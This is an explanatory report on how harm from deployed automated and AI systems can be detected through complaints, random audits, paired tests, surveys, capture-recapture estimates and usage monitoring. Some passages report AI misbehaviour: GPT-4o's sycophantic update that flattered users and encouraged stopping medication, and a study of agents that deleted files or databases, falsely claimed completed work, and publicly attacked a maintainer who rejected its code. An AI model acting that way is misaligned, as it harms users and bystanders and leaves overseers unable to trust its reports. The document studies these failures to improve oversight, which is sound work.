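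Dai and colleagues argue that collecting complaints achieves little without the last two steps. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from such patterns. Their criticism may be too harsh, since the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. But VAERS is plainly different, because its staff look for side effects that are reported more often than expected and don't try to settle each patient's case.

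The most important design choice is who runs the channel.

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows when the system changed and can repair it | Can ignore or hide what it finds |
| The operator, such as a hospital | Can change how staff use the system and put pressure on the developer | Can't repair the system itself |
| An outside body | Can use publicity or the courts | Has little information beyond the reports, and often little money |

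An outside body seems the best choice to collect complaints from people on benefits, who may be afraid to complain to the agency that pays them. But the test requires each group's share of everyone affected, which usually only the operator knows. The mortgage trial was possible because US law makes lenders publish data on their applicants. Without a similar duty to publish, an outside body could collect 500 complaints about a benefits system and still not be able to tell whether any group was over-represented.

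Money is also a problem. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay. The non-profit Mozilla used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube's algorithm recommended many of the videos they regretted watching, and that the problem was worse for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study led to any changes. A more successful project, FairFare, collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the results to organise. The data also contributed to new legislation.

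Another choice is who may report. If only users can, a chatbot's channel will exclude the relatives who are often the first to notice a delusion, and a hiring tool's channel will exclude every applicant, because the user is the employer. The form can ask for a chat transcript, which lets an engineer reproduce the fault, and for age or ethnicity, which makes it possible to compare groups, but each extra question will put some people off. An operator could print a link to the form on every decision letter, which would at least tell people that the channel exists.

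The administrator also has to decide what to look for. In a channel for loan refusals, the administrator can test for discrimination from the first day. Reports about a general-purpose chatbot have to be searched for problems that nobody predicted, perhaps by clustering them, and this can't offer the same statistical guarantees. A hospital system tried something similar with software that writes up doctors' appointments. Clinicians' comments revealed types of error that could endanger patients, such as errors about medicines taken on a schedule. But the clinicians could recognize that the software was wrong because they had been at the appointments.

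In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues drew lessons from US reporting systems for medicine, transport and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow list of severe events, and letting users and others report lesser harms voluntarily. Broad reporting duties can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Voluntary systems tend to miss many events, even when they protect the people who report. Aviation's voluntary system, for instance, shields pilots who report a mistake from some penalties, such as licence suspension.

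Their advice makes sense for an agency with a small staff, but it would leave wrongly cut benefits in the voluntary part, where reporting is weakest, because a single lost payment will never look severe next to a plane crash. The agency could define some reportable events by the number of people affected. An operator would then have to report when, say, 1,000 people had lost money to the same fault, though it would still have to discover the fault first.

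### False and organised complaints

When few victims report, a small number of false reports can distort how harm appears to be distributed. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people a system affects and sends 10 of 100 genuine reports. If 20 people then send false reports in the group's name, it accounts for 30 of 120 reports, or 25%, and appears over-represented by a factor of 2.5. If only 0.3% of harmed people report, the 100 genuine reports represent about 33,000 people, and 20 false reports are enough to distort the evidence about all of them.

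Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing review bombing, in which crowds flood a product's page with hostile reviews. They suggest verifying a subset of the reports. This should be fairly easy for automated decisions, since a reporting channel could require the reference number from the decision letter and accept one report per decision. Reports about chatbots are harder to verify, because a user can deliberately provoke a shocking answer and then report it.

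But complaints can be organised and still be true. If a union helps 300 delivery riders fill in the form, the extra reports may be the best evidence available, but they no longer measure how common the harm is. The number of people in the age claim against Workday grew from five to more than 15,000 after the court allowed notices to go out, which doesn't show that the software had become more harmful. The sequential tests have a similar weakness, because in their basic form they assume that the mix of people reporting stays stable. If a television programme with mostly older viewers covers a faulty system, older people may look over-represented even if the software treats everyone equally badly.

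People with few resources often complain only when someone helps them, so discarding every report from an organised campaign would be a mistake. Recording how each person heard about the channel would be better, because an analyst could then examine a campaign's reports separately and check a sample against the operator's files.

### When users approve of the fault

The argument for learning from release also assumes that developers read the signal correctly. OpenAI misread one in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Dai and colleagues describe users' posts about how the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories.

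OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the signals that reward a model for good answers during training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the full release, it ran an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users on the new version with everyone else's, and those on the new version seemed to like it.

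Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it trusted users' reactions over the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first statement, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A larger trial would not have solved the problem. Suppose 90% of users give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them and 70% to one that corrects them. In a trial with ten users, the better answer might score higher by luck, but in a trial with 10,000, the flattering one will almost certainly score higher. More data helps only if people approve of what is good for them. A user who wants to stop taking her medication may happily approve of an answer that tells her to stop, and she will have rated it before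 she becomes ill.

Benefits software doesn't have quite this problem, because people rarely approve of losing money. But an operator can make a similar mistake by surveying only successful applicants. Suppose an online form wrongly rejects one applicant in ten, and the agency asks for feedback only on the page that confirms an award. The ratings could be excellent, and might even improve if the form rejected more of the people who found it difficult.

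The same episode is also good evidence that developers can learn from releasing a system. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Few of the public agencies described earlier corrected anything in under a year. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

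Dai and colleagues think luck played a part. The new behaviour affected many kinds of users at once, and the answers were often funny or outrageous enough to share. Likes and reposts gave a rough count of the complaints, and OpenAI had an earlier version to go back to. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun before the update, so withdrawing it could not have fully solved the problem. They also came to light as separate family stories, without a sudden change that thousands of people could notice on the same weekend. A user whom the chatbot has gradually convinced that he is a prophet may also rate all its answers positively.

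## Ways to find harm without waiting for complaints

An agency can find out how often its software is wrong by rechecking a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed. Outsiders who can't see the files can send in test applications, survey people or search their online posts. Each method misses some kinds of harm.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | What it misses |
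|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-examination | A sample of decisions and their files | An error rate | Reviewers' time | Very rare errors, and people who never got a decision |
| Paired tests | Applications that differ in one feature | The effect of that feature | Preparing many applications | Features nobody thought to test |
| Outcome statistics | Results for everyone, by group | Gaps between groups | Collecting sensitive data | Errors that affect all groups equally |
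| Surveys | Answers from a sample of people | Harms people noticed, and what they did next | Interviews | Harms they didn't notice |
| Searches of public posts | Posts and screenshots | Examples, including new kinds of failure | Sorting millions of posts | People who don't post |
| Two-list estimates | Two lists of known cases | An estimate of the cases on neither list | Matching the names | Cases that could never reach either list |
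| Usage data | Records of how people use a product | Patterns across many users | Users' privacy | People who never use the product |

### Rechecking a random sample

Every US state rechecks a sample of denied unemployment claims. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) requires states to draw the sample weekly and to select 150 denials a year of each of three types: those based on past earnings, on how the job ended, and on whether the claimant still meets conditions such as looking for work. Investigators read the file and conduct new interviews.

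*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper, meaning that the claimant was entitled to benefits. In 2023, 11.26% of denials about past earnings were improper, or roughly 161,000 of 1.43 million. In Georgia the rate was 34.81%, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in these denials. A claimant might notice that her own wages were wrong, but it took a sample of denials to show that wage records were the state's main problem.

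The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In California, 97% of denials about past earnings contained an error, but only 26% were improper, because most of the errors were procedural and didn't change the outcome. The figures combine decisions by staff and software, so they don't show which makes more mistakes.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the government inspector HHS OIG, examined 250 cases in which health insurers refused to approve treatment and 250 in which they refused to pay, all from one week in June 2019. In 13% of the refusals to approve treatment, the request met Medicare's coverage rules. The same was true of 18% of the refusals to pay, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022). Common Dreams (2022)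 reports that the insurers refused to approve 12,273 treatments that week, so about 1,600 of those refusals were probably wrong.

When patients or doctors appealed such refusals in 2023, insurers overturned more than 80% of them. The years differ, and a doctor may send extra documents with an appeal, but the appealed refusals were almost certainly much less justified than the rest. In Michigan, by contrast, the fraud findings that nobody appealed were wrong nearly as often as the ones people appealed. In both cases, nobody could have predicted from the appeals alone how often the other decisions were wrong.

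### How many decisions to check

The number of cases needed for a given precision is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, an agency must check 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or about 753 decisions. It would expect to find around 15 errors. The required sample size is practically the same whether the software makes 100,000 decisions a year or 10 million. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many decisions, about 3,000.

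The unemployment audits use samples of 150. At an error rate of 35%, a sample that size has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is small enough to show that Georgia is doing worse than the country as a whole. If the true rate were 2%, the margin would be 2.2 points, so the audit could barely distinguish the system from one that made no errors.

Random samples often miss rare, disastrous errors. If software makes a ruinous mistake in one case in 10,000, a sample of 753 cases has only a 7% chance of including one. An agency can improve its chances by checking a larger share of the decisions that have high stakes or unusual features. It can then weight the cases to correct for this uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

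The sample can also show how well the ordinary appeals process works. The Department of Labor publishes a second error rate that leaves out denials the state corrected or a judge reversed before the audit finished. If the full rate were 12% and the second rate 11%, the ordinary process would have caught only one error in twelve by then.

### Applications that differ in one feature

In a paired test, someone submits two applications that are identical except for one feature, such as age. Hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an applicant who gave her real date of birth, but she got an interview when she applied again with a more recent one. Her two applications were better evidence than Derek Mobley's hundred because they differed only in the date of birth.

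Testing decisions made by people takes many more applications, because luck plays a larger part in them. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 80,000 invented applications to 108 companies. Applicants with distinctively black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the gap. If a quarter of applications get a reply, detecting a two-point gap takes more than 7,000 applications with each type of name.

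An operator can test its own software far more cheaply by running a copy of a real file with one detail changed and comparing the results. An outsider usually can't test benefits software this way, since inventing a claimant may be a crime and the agency would check the claimant's identity anyway. Paired tests can also give false reassurance. If software ignores names but penalises a postcode where most residents are black, a tester who changes only the name will miss the bias.

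### Comparing outcomes between groups

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that picked patients for extra medical help. Among patients with the same risk score, the black patients were sicker, because the software predicted what a patient's care would cost and the health system had spent less on black patients with the same needs. Correcting this would have raised the black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Complaints were unlikely to reveal the problem, because a patient would have had to know her own score and the health of others with the same score.

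The researchers needed data on race, which many operators don't hold. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets developers and operators use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data would work. They must delete the data afterwards and cannot share it, which protects the people it describes but makes it harder for outside researchers to check the analysis. The amendment doesn't require most operators to look for bias this way, so an agency that would rather not know about bias can choose not to collect the data.

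### Asking people

Surveys can find problems that people don't formally report. In KFF's 2023 survey, 58% of insured adults said they had a problem with their health insurance in the past year, but few had filed an appeal. Surveys can also measure how many people use a system that might harm them. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, and 12% used them specifically for emotional support. They recommend using surveys and data from the platforms to find harms that are too private or too thinly spread to show up in individual reports.

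General surveys work badly for rare harms. Suppose software has wrongly stopped the benefits of one adult in 1,000. A survey of 2,000 adults would reach about two of them. If 1% of the others misread the question and said yes, the survey would produce about 20 false reports and two true ones. An agency could largely avoid both problems by surveying 500 people from its own list of stopped claims and comparing their answers with their case files.

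### Searching public posts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social media platform X for cases in which AI systems had covertly pursued goals their users or developers did not want, or had shown related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or shock, and that included an image or a link to a conversation.
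2. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420.
3. A stronger model scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that one, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When the volunteer who maintained it rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Other agents deleted files or databases, or claimed to have done work they hadn't. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the 698 incidents.

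Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Companies released several new models for agents during those months, so people may simply have been using agents more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate an incident rate without knowing how many interactions there were.

The researchers also expect heavy under-reporting. Confidentiality rules may prevent programmers from sharing conversations, people with less technical knowledge may not realise that anything odd has happened, and X attracts a lot of technology professionals. The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that measuring the difference would require the developers' internal data.

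Some of the 698 may be false alarms. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, where it agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. That test is far too small to rule out an error rate of 0.3%, and if the model wrongly passed 0.3% of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about 550 of the 895. The count could therefore include many events that never happened, while also missing most of the real ones.

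### Estimating hidden cases from two lists

If two lists of victims overlap, the size of the overlap can suggest how many people are on neither. Suppose a legal aid charity knows of 200 people whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped, an ombudsman knows of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The charity knows about 30 of the ombudsman's 150 cases, or 20%. If it also knows about 20% of all cases, its 200 cases imply a total of 1,000:

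total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different people, so about 680 would be on neither.

This assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. The assumption fails badly if both lists come from the news. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, but newspapers covered only 300. One database picks up 200 of those 300 and another independently picks up 150. The second will include about half of the first, so the overlap will be about 100 and the formula gives (200 × 150) / 100 = 300. The estimate is accurate for the cases in the news, but it leaves out the 700 that no newspaper covered.

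The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely on news reports, so they overlap too much, and an estimate based on comparing them would be too low. Lists can also overlap too little. If an ombudsman turns away anyone a charity is already helping, an estimate based on their two lists will be too high.

In 2015, US government statisticians used two official lists to estimate that American police killed an average of about 930 people a year in 2003 to 2009 and 2011. They estimated that more than a quarter of these deaths were on neither list. The Guardian then counted more than 1,100 deaths in 2015. It covered a different year and used a somewhat broader definition, but the statisticians' estimate would also be too low if well-documented killings were more likely to appear on both lists.

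A random audit makes a much better second list, because complaining doesn't affect who is in it. If an agency rechecks a random sample of decisions and finds 40 people who were wrongly refused, two of whom had complained, the reporting rate is about 5%. With only two complaints, the true rate could easily be as low as 1% or as high as 15%, but a larger sample would narrow the range.

### What developers can see in usage data

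A chatbot's developer can look for problems in conversations that nobody reported, as OpenAI did to estimate suicidal planning among its users. Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts a description of each group. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, and the people running the accounts were unlikely to complain.

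Clio reduces the loss of privacy by removing personal details and hiding very small groups, but this can also hide rare harms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites Clio's developers on this trade-off between privacy and detail. The developers also concede that Clio cannot definitively establish what users intended or directly observe AI's full effects on society.

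Usage data can be particularly misleading when people use a chatbot to make decisions about others. If a manager asks a chatbot to choose the best five of 100 job applicants and thanks it for the answer, the developer sees a satisfied user. The 95 rejected applicants weren't part of the conversation, so their views aren't in the data. The developer could search for conversations about hiring and test the model's choices for bias, but it usually wouldn't learn whom the manager hired or how well a rejected applicant would have done. It may also have promised business customers not to examine or share their data.

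### Insiders, journalists, auditors and ombudsmen

People inside an organisation can reveal how it makes decisions, which individual files may not show. In 2023 ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with former staff to report that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims for doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A patient's file would have shown that a doctor had signed the refusal. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

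Insiders need someone who will act on what they say. Colleen Taylor warned her superiors about Robodebt and nothing changed, whereas Cigna's former employees spoke to reporters who could publish their accounts. But journalists choose stories they expect people to read, so they are better at exposing a bad practice than at measuring how common it is.

Auditors can demand records and examine systems that nobody has complained about. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six failed its basic requirements. The requirements covered areas such as privacy, security and bias, so a failure didn't necessarily mean that anyone had been harmed.

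Ombudsmen usually start from complaints but can investigate how everyone in the same position was treated. People in New South Wales complained that the state had emptied their bank accounts to collect unpaid fines. The state's ombudsman reported in 2021 that software had been issuing the orders to take the money, and published legal advice that the original process was unlawful because no official had made the decision. By then the state had changed the system to leave people a minimum balance. Ombudsmen still depend on honest answers from the agencies they investigate, which the Australian ombudsman did not get before clearing Robodebt.

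### Who has to monitor

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to a written plan. The 2026 amendment gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits take effect. Developers and operators of high-risk systems that are intended for public authorities and already in use have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

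The amendment also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, get documents about a system through the market regulator. This could help people who never complained, but only if someone has recorded the information that would reveal the harm.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit under Measure 3.5 to monitoring their most powerful models after release. Mengesha and colleagues note that the code, like Article 72, doesn't specify a method, so a company could perhaps comply by studying only its own users' conversations.

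The NIST report imposes no duties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops to divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. The harm to a rejected job applicant is hard to place in this scheme, because she never interacts with the system and her loss is too small to register as an effect on society. Rao and colleagues do recognise that harm can be spread over thousands of people, none of whom may be able to see it. They also found that monitors often lack correct answers to compare with a system's output. Rechecking a sample of decisions would provide those answers.

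### Cost, privacy, gaming and self-checking

Workshop participants told NIST that some organisations avoid monitoring because of the cost. This is a weak excuse for a large agency. If each of the 753 checks took two hours at $50 an hour, they would cost about $75,000 in total, while MiDAS cost $47 million. The objection is stronger for small operators, because a letting agent who makes 200 decisions a year would have to recheck 158 of them for the same precision. It would make more sense for the developer to pool decisions from all its customers and check a sample of them.

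Rechecking also means that strangers read the files of people who never asked for a review, and those people may have to do extra work. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns claimants that failing to answer an unemployment audit in full can interrupt their benefits, so an audit meant to find wrongful denials could lead to another one. An agency could instead make the interview voluntary and publish how many people didn't reply.

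Any published error rate gives the operator a reason to game it. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B* says the sample of denied claims covers only formal, documented decisions. A state could therefore lower its rate of improper denials by leaving doubtful claims undecided. Sampling undecided claims too would remove most of the benefit.

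The hardest objection to answer is that operators usually check their own decisions. The investigators who audit unemployment denials work for the same state that issued them, although the federal government sets the method and monitors the quality of the audits. An outside reviewer can recheck a sample of the audits, but a small one isn't enough. If a state's investigators had wrongly judged 1% of the denials they audited to be correct, a reviewer would have to recheck about 300 of those audited denials to have a 95% chance of finding even one mistake. The reviewer should also choose the sample, because the operator could leave out the worst files.
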